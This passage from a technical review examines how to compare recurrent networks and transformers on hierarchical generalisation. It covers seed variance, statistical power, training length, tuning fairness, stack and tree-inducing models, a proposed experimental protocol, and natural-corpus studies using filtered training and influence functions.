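Recurrent networks also vary between runs. McCoy and colleagues trained simple RNNs with content-based attention that differed only in their random seeds, and the networks' first-word accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. A researcher who trained just one could have reported either a strong linear or a strong hierarchical preference. The range alone does not show whether the scores formed two clusters or were spread evenly. Early stopping ended all of these runs, so it is also unknown whether the scores would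 have changed with more training.

Recent studies of grokking in arithmetic also give reasons for caution, though the task is different. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), networks trained near the boundary between success and failure differed by chance in whether they generalised within 150,000 steps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent discoveries from single runs, including that training on a GPU suppresses grokking. When the researchers trained many runs, they found that all three were effects of the random seed.

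Longer training can also undo generalisation. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), the main run's test accuracy had dropped to 0.46 after 20,000 passes through the data. One or two of the four other runs also collapsed late, while the rest kept or recovered their accuracy. So the last step of a long run is not necessarily the point at which a network has finished learning, and a curve of the score throughout training is more informative than the score at any single step.

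### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter trains ten transformers and ten LSTMs, and each model settles completely on one rule. If six transformers and four LSTMs learn the hierarchical rule, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily. If architecture made no difference, the ten hierarchical runs would be distributed at random among the twenty. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten runs out of twenty, and $252^2$ = 63,504 of them put five in each group. An even split therefore has a probability of about 0.34. Every other split is at least as uneven as six against four, so the probability of a difference this large or larger is

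$$p = 1 - \frac{63{,}504}{184{,}756} \approx 0.66$$

With ten runs of each architecture, seven successes against three gives a p-value of 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while eight against two gives 0.02.

To plan an experiment, one can ask how many runs would reveal a true difference of 60 against 40 per cent. A common target is 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would find a significant difference. The standard approximation for the number of runs per architecture is

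$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \cdot 0.4 + 0.4 \cdot 0.6}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 97$$

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, and 0.5 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation, so it needs about 107.

McCoy and colleagues came close to this with 100 runs per architecture. Petty and Frank trained ten, Murty and colleagues trained ten for each depth, and Ahuja and colleagues and DuSell and Cotterell trained five. Five or ten runs are enough when the difference is extreme and the runs agree. For example, Petty and Frank's transformers almost always followed the linear rule on questions, and more runs would probably not change the conclusion about those networks under that training procedure. But five or ten runs are too few to rank two architectures that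 both succeed about half the time.

The median can exaggerate a small difference between architectures. In the example, six of the ten transformers score 100 per cent and four score 0, while four of the ten LSTMs score 100 and six score 0. The median of ten runs is halfway between the fifth and sixth ranked scores, so it is 100 per cent for the transformers and 0 for the LSTMs. This looks like the largest possible difference, although the transformers had only two more successful runs. If exactly five runs had succeeded, the median would be 50 per cent, a score that no network obtained.

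Two identical architectures would often appear to differ in this way. If each run has an even chance of adopting the hierarchical rule and scoring 100 per cent, and otherwise scores 0, the median of ten runs will be 100 per cent about 38 per cent of the time and 0 equally often. In about 28 per cent of experiments, one architecture would have a median of 100 per cent and the other a median of 0.

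Error bars can hide differences between runs. When Qin and colleagues plotted accuracy against the mixture of copying examples, they showed the median with bars from the 35th to the 65th percentile. If 15 of 50 runs scored 0 per cent and the other 35 scored 100, the median and both ends of the bar would be 100, and the 15 linear runs would not appear in the plot. Elsewhere in the study, they avoided this by plotting every run as a separate point and by reporting a rule-commitment ratio, the share of runs that scored above 95 or below 5 per cent.

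The mean is more useful than the median here because, when every run is at one of the two extremes, it equals the share of hierarchical runs. But a mean of 60 per cent could also come from ten unstable networks that each choose correctly 60 per cent of the time. Counting the hierarchical, linear and unsettled runs separately distinguishes these cases.

### Whether in-distribution behaviour reveals the rule

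The variation between runs would matter less if a trained network's behaviour on ordinary examples showed which rule it would apply to new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for such signs in hundreds of small transformers. They trained 79 of these on the question task using the procedure of Qin and colleagues, with the same architecture and objective and essentially only the random seed varying. All 79 scored 100 per cent in distribution, but on the generalisation set they separated into a linear cluster and a hierarchical one, so in-distribution accuracy did not predict which rule a network would apply.

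Attention on the same in-distribution sentences was a better predictor of how a network generalised. Fifty-nine networks had a head in the first three layers that, for at least 80 per cent of the sentences, directed more than a fifth of its attention from the question marker to the main clause's auxiliary. Of these networks, 76 per cent chose the hierarchical answer more than half the time on the generalisation set, and this group made up 85 per cent of all the networks that did so. That works out to about 45 of the 59 networks with the head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The difference is real, but anyone using the head to predict a single network's rule would be wrong about a quarter of the time or more.

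The head also does not seem to produce the rule. When Li and colleagues replaced its attention with equal weights on all the available words, hierarchical accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. They argue that such an attention pattern can be a useful sign of the rule even if it is not part of the mechanism.

Their other experiment used 270 transformers that classified strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The test strings, such as `())(`, have equal numbers but do not nest. All the transformers reached at least 99 per cent in-distribution accuracy, but only 53 per cent had settled on one of the two rules by the end of training. Those that settled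 on nesting often did so long after their in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, as in structural grokking.

In this experiment, Li and colleagues also varied the initial weights and the order of the examples independently, though one random seed usually controls both. They found that each had about the same influence, and that changing either one could shift accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 points.

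### Have recurrent networks trained for as long?

The published experiments have mostly trained only transformers well past the point where in-distribution scores levelled off. Comparing the architectures would be straightforward if an LSTM and a transformer had both been trained that long on the question task.

| Study | Networks | Length of training | Runs per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | simple RNN, GRU, LSTM | at least 1.5 passes, then early stopping | 100 |
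| Petty and Frank | GRU, LSTM, transformer | at most 100 passes, with early stopping | 10 |
| Murty and colleagues | transformer | 300,000 steps | 10 per depth |
| Qin and colleagues | transformer | 300,000 steps | 50 per data set |
| Ahuja and colleagues | transformer | 300,000 steps on questions (24 passes) | 5 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | GRU with two layers | 300,000 steps on questions (24 passes) | not stated |
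| DuSell and Cotterell | simple RNN, LSTM, transformer | until convergence | 5 |

Petty and Frank allowed more passes through the data than any of the later studies, but early stopping could end a run long before the limit, so the limit is a poor guide to how long the networks actually trained.

The only recurrent network known to have trained as long as the transformers on this task is the GRU in Ahuja and colleagues' preprint. It still failed under the sequence-to-sequence objective after 300,000 steps, which suggests that McCoy and colleagues' GRUs would not have changed their rule merely by training longer on the same objective. Nobody appears to have published the same test for LSTMs or simple RNNs. DuSell and Cotterell's LSTMs and simple RNNs had not learned the in-distribution task when training ended, so their preferences cannot show what they would prefer after learning it.

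On the bracket task, Li and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers at the end of training. Every LSTM that had learned the task scored above 60 per cent on the test strings, so all were closer to the nesting rule. The transformers mostly clustered near 0, with a smaller cluster near 90 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs have a hierarchical bias and transformers do not, the opposite of what the 2020 results on the question task suggested.

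That conclusion depends heavily on the transformers' depth. Of the 66 transformers that scored exactly 0, 61 had a single layer, and only 2 per cent of the two-layer transformers scored below 20 per cent. The LSTMs also had more weights, about 250,000 compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers.

The LSTMs may have succeeded on the nesting rule because they can count. With only one type of bracket, a network can check nesting by adding one at each opening bracket, subtracting one at each closing bracket, and rejecting any string whose count falls below zero. An LSTM's cell state is well suited to this. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the same ability pushed LSTMs towards the linear rule on questions.

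Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, trained a small LSTM on addition with remainders for up to 100,000 passes through the training data and saw no delayed generalisation, whereas their transformers did generalise late. They suggest the reason may be weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they used for the transformers but not the LSTM.

A similar imbalance distorted an early version of the comparison in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026). Transformers at first seemed to take 2.18 times as long to generalise as plain feed-forward networks, which have neither attention nor recurrence, but most of that gap came from a poorly chosen weight decay for the transformers. Training an LSTM and a transformer for the same 300,000 steps would therefore not make the comparison fair if the training settings suited only one of them.

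## Giving the architectures an equal chance

Suppose an LSTM and a transformer are both trained until their answers stop changing, and the transformer fronts the main clause's auxiliary more often. The difference might come from attention or from a learning rate that happened to suit transformers. How to rule out the learning rate depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

Isolating the effect of recurrence or attention requires a controlled comparison, which changes the architecture and keeps the data, training objective, optimiser, number of weights and length of training the same. To find out which family of networks generalises more hierarchically at its best, an experimenter needs a tuned comparison, which puts the same effort into tuning each architecture and lets the settings differ. A claim that LSTMs are better models of a child's learning than transformers also needs a tuned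 comparison, because a badly trained network would not be a sensible model of a child.

### Size, depth and tuning

Experimenters most often match the number of weights, but networks matched this way can still differ in memory. By the equations in the first section, a layer with $d$ units and input vectors of length $d$ has about $2d^2$ weights in a simple RNN, $6d^2$ in a GRU and $8d^2$ in an LSTM. Petty and Frank gave their GRUs and LSTMs 256 units each, so a GRU layer had about 394,000 weights and an LSTM layer about 525,000. Cutting the LSTM layer to 394,000 weights would have left it about 220 units to store the sentence, compared with the GRU's 256.

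A comparison at a single size can also miss a preference that both architectures have. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), each symbol in a sequence depended either on the one before it or on the three before it, and the networks had to work out which from the sequence itself. Any sequence that fits a one-symbol rule also fits a three-symbol rule, so choosing the one-symbol rule shows a preference for simplicity. Both transformers and LSTMs showed this preference, but the LSTMs had to be much larger to show it consistently. A comparison at one small size would have suggested that only transformers have it.

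If the models differ in size, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of architecture. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) drew settings for transformers and LSTMs from separate ranges, and on one task the median transformer had 32,514 weights and the median LSTM had 46,530. That suits a comparison of tuned models but can't isolate the effect of recurrence. Sometimes experimenters can't match the sizes. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about 160 million weights to copy strings, but the largest LSTM they managed to train had about 40 million.

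Matching depth also favours one architecture or the other: one layer each would favour the LSTM, and six layers each would favour the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a two-layer LSTM language model did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every scale. Two-layer transformers rarely or never came to prefer the hierarchical rule on questions, while most of those with intermediate depths did.

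The same goes for learning rates and initial weights. A new architecture can look good or bad depending on whether it suits the settings already in use, which come from years of tuning transformers. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) calls this the "Parameterization Lottery". To address it, the paper ran 100 trials for each of two architectures, drawing settings at random from the same ranges.

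Giving each architecture the same number of trials does not guarantee an equal chance when that number is small. Suppose one architecture trains well at half the learning rates in the search range and another at only a tenth. A search of ten random trials will find no good rate about 0.1 per cent of the time for the first architecture ($0.5^{10}$) and about 35 per cent of the time for the second ($0.9^{10}$). With 100 trials, both searches will almost always find a good rate.

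As with early stopping, the best settings from the trials have to be chosen by loss or accuracy on in-distribution data. But settings that do equally well on that data can lead a network to learn different rules. McCoy and colleagues reported that the learning rate and the size of the state can both change how a network generalises. Reporting only the best setting therefore makes the result depend partly on luck, and reporting every setting under which the network learned the task is more informative.

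### Training time, accuracy and perplexity

Training every architecture for the same number of steps can leave one undertrained. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 symbols from about a hundredth of the examples that the best network with a fixed-size state needed. Giving every architecture the same computing time instead penalises those that run slowly. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, gave each of their English models 48 hours on one GPU. A transformer took 10 minutes per 1,000 steps and the slowest model took 28, so the transformer had time for about 288,000 steps and the slowest model for about 103,000. Arps and colleagues then continued the best run of each architecture to 500,000 steps.

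In-distribution accuracy and perplexity differ from the other controls because they are results of training, not settings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. If one architecture learns faster, matching perplexity means stopping it early, which removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Models with equal perplexity can also differ in ability. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba, a modern network with a fixed-size state, with Pythia transformers of similar size. Mamba had lower perplexity on a large collection of text but was much worse at looking up a number in a phone book in its input. For the ambiguous-training test, it makes more sense to require every network to reach a minimum in-distribution accuracy than to make the accuracies equal.

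### The same test under two recipes

The transformer experiments of 2021 and 2023 show how much a result can depend on these choices. Both used McCoy and colleagues' question data.

| Setting | Petty and Frank, 2021 | Murty and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | encoder-decoder | decoder-only |
| Words to predict | the output | input and output |
| Layers | 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 4 |
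| Length of vectors | 128 | 512 |
| Optimiser | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | AdamW, learning rate 0.0001 after a gradual start |
| Length of training | up to 100 passes, early stopping | 300,000 steps |
| Runs | 10 | 10 per depth |
| Recurrent networks in the study | GRU, LSTM | none |
| First-word accuracy on questions | median 0.03% | mean nearly 90% at the best depth |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every weight, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. Only the number of attention heads and runs stayed the same. Murty and colleagues credited their result to longer training and a suitable depth, and Ahuja and colleagues later showed that the objective mattered too. The 2023 experiments did not isolate the effects of the optimiser or the longer vectors.

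The 2023 recipe was never applied to a GRU, so comparing its 90 per cent with the 32.9 per cent that the best GRU reached in 2021 does not show that transformers are more hierarchical. Petty and Frank's own comparison is sounder because all their networks had the same optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule, and all averaged at least 95 per cent full-sentence accuracy in distribution. However, its conclusion about transformers and recurrent networks applies only to the 2021 recipe, which turned out to suit transformers badly.

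### Three architectures at 200,000 weights

DuSell and Cotterell compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers using the same language-modelling objective and about 200,000 weights for each network. A program adjusted each network's width to reach that size. The recurrent networks had three layers and the transformers five. Leaving aside the small vocabulary tables, this works out at about 180 units per layer for the simple RNN, 90 for the LSTM and 70 for the transformer.

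For each architecture, DuSell and Cotterell trained ten networks for up to five passes through the data, with random batch sizes and with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. They then trained five new networks with the settings that gave the lowest validation loss, using early stopping. They used Adam, which adapts its steps as AdamW does but applies no weight decay. In their experiments, AdamW generally weakened hierarchical generalisation. But Murty and colleagues' successful transformers had used AdamW, so the effect of weight decay seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

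Only the transformers did well on the in-distribution test for both question tasks and both versions of the tense task, so we can infer little about the recurrent networks' bias from their scores. For this reason, DuSell and Cotterell left networks that scored below 90 per cent out of their main results.

The English passive is the only English task on which the study can compare a recurrent network with a transformer after both had learned it, because the simple RNNs learned it too. The transformers put the object's noun first, as the hierarchical rule requires, with a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.06 for the simple RNNs. But the simple RNNs followed the linear rule only 15 per cent of the time, so they mostly followed neither rule. The comparison favours the transformers, but their scores had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs.

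### Why a fixed-size state makes copying hard

DuSell and Cotterell blame the recurrent networks' failure on the bottleneck of a fixed-size state, and Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit of this kind. If the state holds $m$ bits, it has at most $2^m$ different values, and two strings that lead to the same value must produce the same copy. For random strings of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$, the probability of an error is therefore greater than

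$$1 - \frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

A transformer avoids the limit because it keeps a vector for every position. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds where its last few output symbols occur in the input, then outputs the symbol that comes next in the input.

The LSTM's state was more than big enough for the question task. A ten-word statement from a 75-word vocabulary carries at most 62 bits ($10 \times \log_2 75$), and 90 numbers stored with 32 bits each hold 2,880. The difficulty must therefore be in learning to use the state. Jelassi and colleagues also distinguish between having enough memory and learning to use it, and found that LSTMs learned to copy short strings but never strings of 300 symbols. Since McCoy and colleagues' larger LSTM without attention did learn the task, the failures at 200,000 weights seem to result from that size and training procedure. Training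 wider LSTMs, with more than ten trials to find their settings, would test this.

### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell were mainly interested in networks with a stack, whose last-in, first-out order suits nested structure. In *the newts who don't fly do see my yak*, a network could push a vector for *newts*, push another for the relative clause, and pop the second when the clause ends. The vector for *newts* would then be back on top of the stack at *do*, which has to agree with *newts*.

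Pushing and popping are all-or-nothing, but training works by gradual adjustment. In a superposition stack, the network therefore assigns weights to pushing, popping and doing nothing, which add up to 1. It computes the stack that would result from each action and averages the three using these weights. Suppose the stack holds only a vector $A$ above a bottom vector of zeros, and the network pushes $v$ with weight 0.8, does nothing with weight 0.1 and pops with weight 0.1. The new top is then $0.8v + 0.1A$, since popping would leave the zero vector on top. Because training can adjust the weights gradually, the network can learn when to push without being told.

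The nondeterministic stack goes further by following all possible sequences of actions at once. Each sequence $\pi$ has a weight $\psi(\pi)$, the product of the weights of its actions, and leaves some vector $v(\pi)$ on top. The network reads the weighted average

$$r = \frac{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)\, v(\pi)}{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)}$$

and an efficient algorithm computes it without listing the sequences. (The full version keeps a separate entry for each combination of state and top symbol.) This lets the network keep several analyses of an unfinished sentence open.

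In the recurrent networks, the last layer's state controls the stack, and what is read from the stack becomes part of the next input. In the transformers, DuSell and Cotterell replaced ordinary attention with a stack in the third layer, or in the second and fourth. The remaining layers kept ordinary attention, which the network needs to copy the statement's words into the question in their original order, because a stack returns them in reverse.

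The table shows average probabilities on the generalisation sets. Every transformer here scored at least 0.99 in distribution.

| Transformer | Questions: whole output, hierarchical | Questions: whole output, linear | Questions: first word, hierarchical | Tense with *do*: main verb, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no stack | 0.005 | 0.112 | 0.645 | 0.145 |
| one superposition stack | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.370 |
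| two superposition stacks | 0.161 | 0.222 | 0.697 | 0.128 |
| one nondeterministic stack | 0.318 | 0.018 | 0.732 | 0.476 |
| two nondeterministic stacks | 0.191 | 0.067 | 0.862 | 0.167 |

The 32 per cent of completely correct questions mentioned earlier came from the transformer with one nondeterministic stack, while the ordinary transformer of the same size reached 0.5 per cent. The 32 per cent is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, and the stack model still assigned about two-thirds of the probability to outputs that follow neither rule throughout.

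The stack did not produce a general hierarchical bias. On tense with *do*, the best stack transformer split almost evenly between the hierarchical rule (0.476) and the linear one (0.523). On McCoy and colleagues' original tense task, where every verb has its own forms, it scored only 0.06, against 0.09 for the transformer without a stack. The recurrent networks also did poorly with stacks. On English questions, the best of them reached an in-distribution score of 0.118, and the simple RNN fell from 0.465 without a stack to below 0.03 with one.

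### Networks that build their own trees

A stack gives a network somewhere to keep unfinished phrases, while structure-inducing networks compute an explicit tree, or links between words, from plain text. Arps and colleagues compared three structure-inducing networks with an ordinary transformer. Each English model had about 15 million weights, and each structure-inducing network was trained with three random seeds. On BLiMP, a set of minimal pairs covering twelve grammatical phenomena, the transformer chose the grammatical sentence 76.3 per cent of the time and the best structure-inducing network 73.5 per cent. One of the other two, GPST, did best on long-distance dependencies between brackets. All three built noticeably different trees when retrained on the same English text with another seed, so it is hard to attribute any score to a particular analysis of the sentences.

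Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, tested a network of this kind. The Tree Transformer groups neighbouring words into progressively larger units and limits attention to words in the same unit. Ginn trained it to detect agreement errors on ambiguous sentences, for which the nearest-noun rule and the hierarchical rule gave the same answer, then tested it on sentences for which they gave different answers. Over ten runs, it averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 66.1, compared with 67.4 for an ordinary transformer. The ordered-neurons LSTM had failed in the same way on questions.

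Ginn's comparison came close to changing only the architecture. The Tree Transformer's published code could not match a standard transformer even with its special attention switched off, so the two programs must have differed in some other way. Ginn therefore rebuilt the special attention inside the standard program to keep those other differences out of the comparison.

### One framework, different inputs

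Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rebuilt an LSTM and a transformer in one framework so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. In each episode of their task, which differs from the ambiguous-training test, made-up words stand for colours or for operations such as repetition, and the network has to translate new phrases after receiving 14 examples.

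Willkomm and colleagues gave the LSTM and the transformer the same data, loss, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. They also raised the LSTM's batch size from 1 episode to 25, to match the transformer's. This put the LSTM at a disadvantage. It translated 24.8 per cent of new phrases correctly with the larger batch size, and 66 per cent when they restored the original one.

The networks also received different inputs. The transformer processed the new phrase together with the 14 examples, while the LSTM's main input was the phrase alone, with the examples in a separate memory. When Willkomm and colleagues added the examples to the LSTM's input, its accuracy rose to 87.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the transformer. But the LSTM kept its memory, so it now received the examples twice. The networks still differed in depth, width, number of passes through the training data and dropout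 (the share of values randomly switched off during training), and Willkomm and colleagues trained each configuration only once. For these reasons, the seven-point gap is not evidence about the effect of recurrence.

A similar problem arises in the question task, because a recurrent network without attention has only its final state to work from. Adding attention removes that difference, but researchers must then choose a type of attention, and that choice affected which rule McCoy and colleagues' GRUs adopted.

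### Positive and negative controls

An experiment can also include a positive control, a case that the experimenter already knows should succeed. For the ambiguous-training test, the simplest is a fresh copy of the same network trained on examples that only the hierarchical rule explains, as in McCoy and colleagues' check on their GRU. The tree-structured GRU given correct parse trees is a positive control for the test itself, because its high score shows that a network with the right bias can pass.

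The two Wikipedia training sets of Yamaguchi and colleagues also control for the amount of training data, because they contain the same number of tokens. In the second set, sentences that favour the hierarchical rule replace some of the ambiguous ones. If a network does better on that set, the evidence for the hierarchical rule must be the reason.

A negative control is a model that should fail the test, so if it succeeds, the test is flawed. An n-gram model is one example. Another is McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured GRU with the wrong trees, which did fail.

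### A protocol for the ambiguous-training test

No published comparison of recurrent networks and transformers appears to meet all of the following conditions. Each condition is meant to prevent a failure that occurred in an earlier experiment.

1. Decide between a controlled and a tuned comparison before choosing the settings. Petty and Frank's controlled comparison has often served as a verdict on transformers in general.
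2. Train every architecture on several mixtures of copying examples. Qin and colleagues' transformers adopted either rule depending on the mixture, so a ranking from one data set may reverse on another.
3. Train all the networks on the same objective, then repeat the comparison with a second one. The GRU in Ahuja and colleagues' preprint changed its rule when only the objective changed.
4. Give every network access to the same words at each point, and test recurrent networks both with and without attention. The inputs of Willkomm and colleagues' LSTM changed its accuracy by 63 points.
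5. Build all the networks in one framework, and check that each reproduces its published in-distribution score. Ginn found a difference between programs that had nothing to do with the mechanism under test.
6. Vary size and depth for each architecture instead of matching them at one value. LSTMs can need more weights than transformers to show the same preference, and fewer layers to train well.
7. Run around 100 tuning trials per architecture, include weight decay and batch size, and select on in-distribution data only. Report the results for every setting that passes, since McCoy and colleagues found that such settings can change the rule.
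8. Train long after in-distribution accuracy has levelled off, record scores throughout, and count hierarchical, linear and unsettled runs. Early stopping hid the change of rule in transformers, and medians can exaggerate small differences.
9. Set a threshold for in-distribution accuracy in advance, and report how many runs miss it. The recurrent networks in DuSell and Cotterell's study mostly failed at this point, before any question of bias arose.
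10. Score both the first word and the whole sentence, for both rules, and add test sentences with one relative clause inside another. The transformer without a stack favoured the hierarchical rule by its first words and the linear rule by its whole sentences.
11. Test at least two constructions. The GRU with location-based attention scored 0.78 on questions and 0.00 on tense.
12. Train copies of every network on unambiguous data as positive controls, and score an n-gram model as a negative control. Without them, a low score may only show that a network can't learn the rule, and a high one that the test is too easy.

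The full design needs a lot of compute. Four architectures, three sizes, two objectives and five mixtures of copying examples make 120 combinations, so 100 seeds for each would take 12,000 runs per construction. McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks for their 2020 paper, but most of them for much less time than a transformer needs to change its rule. Starting with ten seeds per combination and adding more only where results vary between seeds would reduce the number of runs.

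## Comparisons on natural text from the same corpus

Most of the networks discussed so far learned artificial languages with a few dozen words. Other researchers have trained LSTMs and transformers from scratch on the same natural text, such as Wikipedia or transcribed speech to children, and tested what each learned about English grammar. This is closer to a child's task, but the experimenter has less control. McCoy and colleagues knew that every training question fitted both rules because they had written the grammar, whereas nobody knows in advance which sentences in a natural corpus favour which rule.

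### Scoring minimal pairs

A language model gives a probability to every sentence, and the usual test on natural text relies on this. Researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and count how often the model gives the grammatical one the better score. A model that guesses gets 50 per cent. For yes/no questions a pair might be:

- *Will the man who did read the book leave?*
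- *Did the man who read the book will leave?*

The linear rule produces the second from *the man who did read the book will leave*. The model never processes that statement and does not have to produce a question.

The score is either the total log probability or the perplexity, which corrects for length:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{n} \log p(x)\right)$$

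Total probability and perplexity can rank two sentences differently. A sentence of eight words with a log probability of −40 has a perplexity of about 148, and one of ten words with −45 has a perplexity of about 90. The first sentence has the higher total probability, but the second has the lower perplexity. For the nine-word pair above, the choice of measure doesn't matter because both sentences contain the same words.

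Frank and Mathis's objection to the 2001 experiment also applies here, since statistics on neighbouring words can favour one sentence of a pair. In this case they may well favour the wrong one, because the unusual sequences *who did read* and *the book leave* both occur in the grammatical sentence. The comparison therefore needs an n-gram baseline.

### Removing a construction from the corpus

Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues (2024) introduced filtered-corpus training, a way to test learning from indirect evidence. They chose a construction, wrote a rule that finds it in parsed sentences, deleted every sentence the rule found, and trained a new model on the rest. They then scored the model on minimal pairs for the missing construction. If accuracy stays high, the model must have learned to judge those pairs from other sentences.

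One of the fifteen constructions concerns reflexive pronouns. In *A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves*, the pronoun has to match *patients* rather than the closer noun *couch*, so *itself* would be wrong. The filter targets sentences in which a reflexive's subject contains a relative clause. Simpler ones, such as *Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves*, remain in the training data.

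Patil and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of roughly comparable size on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The transformers predicted text better, with lower perplexity, but the two architectures did about equally well on the minimal pairs. Both also lost little accuracy when direct evidence for the tested construction was removed from the training data. The transformers did not lose less than the LSTMs, as they should have if they were more strongly biased towards inferring a construction from related ones.

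When the loss is small, however, the model may have inferred the construction from related sentences, or it may have passed the test with a shallow cue that the filter left in place, such as matching the pronoun to the first noun. Filtering shows that a model does not need certain sentences, but not which other sentences it used.

### Tracing the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those other sentences using influence functions. An influence function estimates how much a trained model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more. The behaviour here is the preference for grammatical sentences. For a minimal pair with grammatical sentence $x^+$ and ungrammatical sentence $x^-$, they defined a margin and a loss:

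$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(m)$$

At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, and at a margin of 3 it is only 0.05, so the pairs on which the model is undecided or wrong count most. The score of training sentence $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{q^\top B\, g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B\, g_i}}$$

where $g_i$ records how the model's loss on that sentence changes with each weight, and $q$ does the same for the average loss on the minimal pairs. The score is high when the change in the weights that would improve the model's prediction of the sentence would also strengthen its grammatical preferences. The matrix $B$ adjusts for how sharply the overall training loss rises when a weight moves, and the denominator keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

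Dai and colleagues trained five transformers, differing only in their initial weights, on Patil and colleagues' corpus. For each of the fifteen constructions, they set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained the model from the same initial weights. For comparison, they also deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

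Deleting the influential sentences hurt accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every construction and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another construction's. For the five constructions with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, deleting that many direct examples did less damage than deleting the influential indirect ones.

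The influential sentences shared structure with the tested construction more than they shared vocabulary. Dai and colleagues counted how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence met, and the influential sentences scored a median of 4.7 times higher than random ones. The influential sentence about ESPN's personalities, for example, has a reflexive whose verb has a subject, but it has no relative clause in between. Constructions from the same grammatical category, such as two kinds of agreement, also shared about twice as much of their indirect evidence as unrelated constructions did.

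This makes the first explanation of Patil and colleagues' result more likely, but does not rule out the second. The largest losses were mostly in constructions that the models had barely learned, and the held-out pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used to select the sentences. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the templates rather than the grammar. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, and Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence, so such evidence is not always enough.

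The influence study used only transformers. Applying its method to LSTMs trained on the same sentences would show whether the two architectures learn a construction from the same indirect evidence, which cannot be inferred from equal accuracy.

### Speech to children

Wikipedia sentences average over 20 words, much longer than the sentences children hear. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They removed the children's own speech from the North American English part, which left 9.6 million words, and trained on 90 per cent of them. They searched for good settings separately for each architecture, and chose two layers for the LSTMs and four for the transformers. They ran each architecture ten times.

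On new text from the same source, the transformers had a perplexity of 19.69 and the LSTMs 20.05, both much better than the 24.37 of a 5-gram model, which uses the four preceding words. The transformers and LSTMs also did well on a general set of grammatical minimal pairs.

For yes/no questions, Yedetore and colleagues compared six candidates instead of a pair. They made the six from *The dog who has seen a boy did try* by putting either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. The models most often chose questions like *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?*, which front the first auxiliary but delete the main one. The correct type, *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?*, was the second-rarest choice.

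These two questions differ only in their first word. To reject *has*, a model needs to connect it to *try*, eight words later, because *has* would require *tried*. Neither architecture did so reliably. Only two of the six options consistently refer to the main clause's auxiliary, and together they made up 26 per cent of the LSTMs' choices and 27 per cent of the transformers', below the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

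In a second experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs based on real questions in CHILDES. One group had already learned to predict the next word on the whole corpus, and the other started from scratch. On new examples from the same natural data, nearly all the outputs began with the right word. Among the models that started from scratch, the transformers got 87 per cent of the questions completely right, compared with 68 per cent for the LSTMs. Yedetore and colleagues suspect that this gap arises because the LSTMs' fixed-size state makes it harder to copy words from the input.

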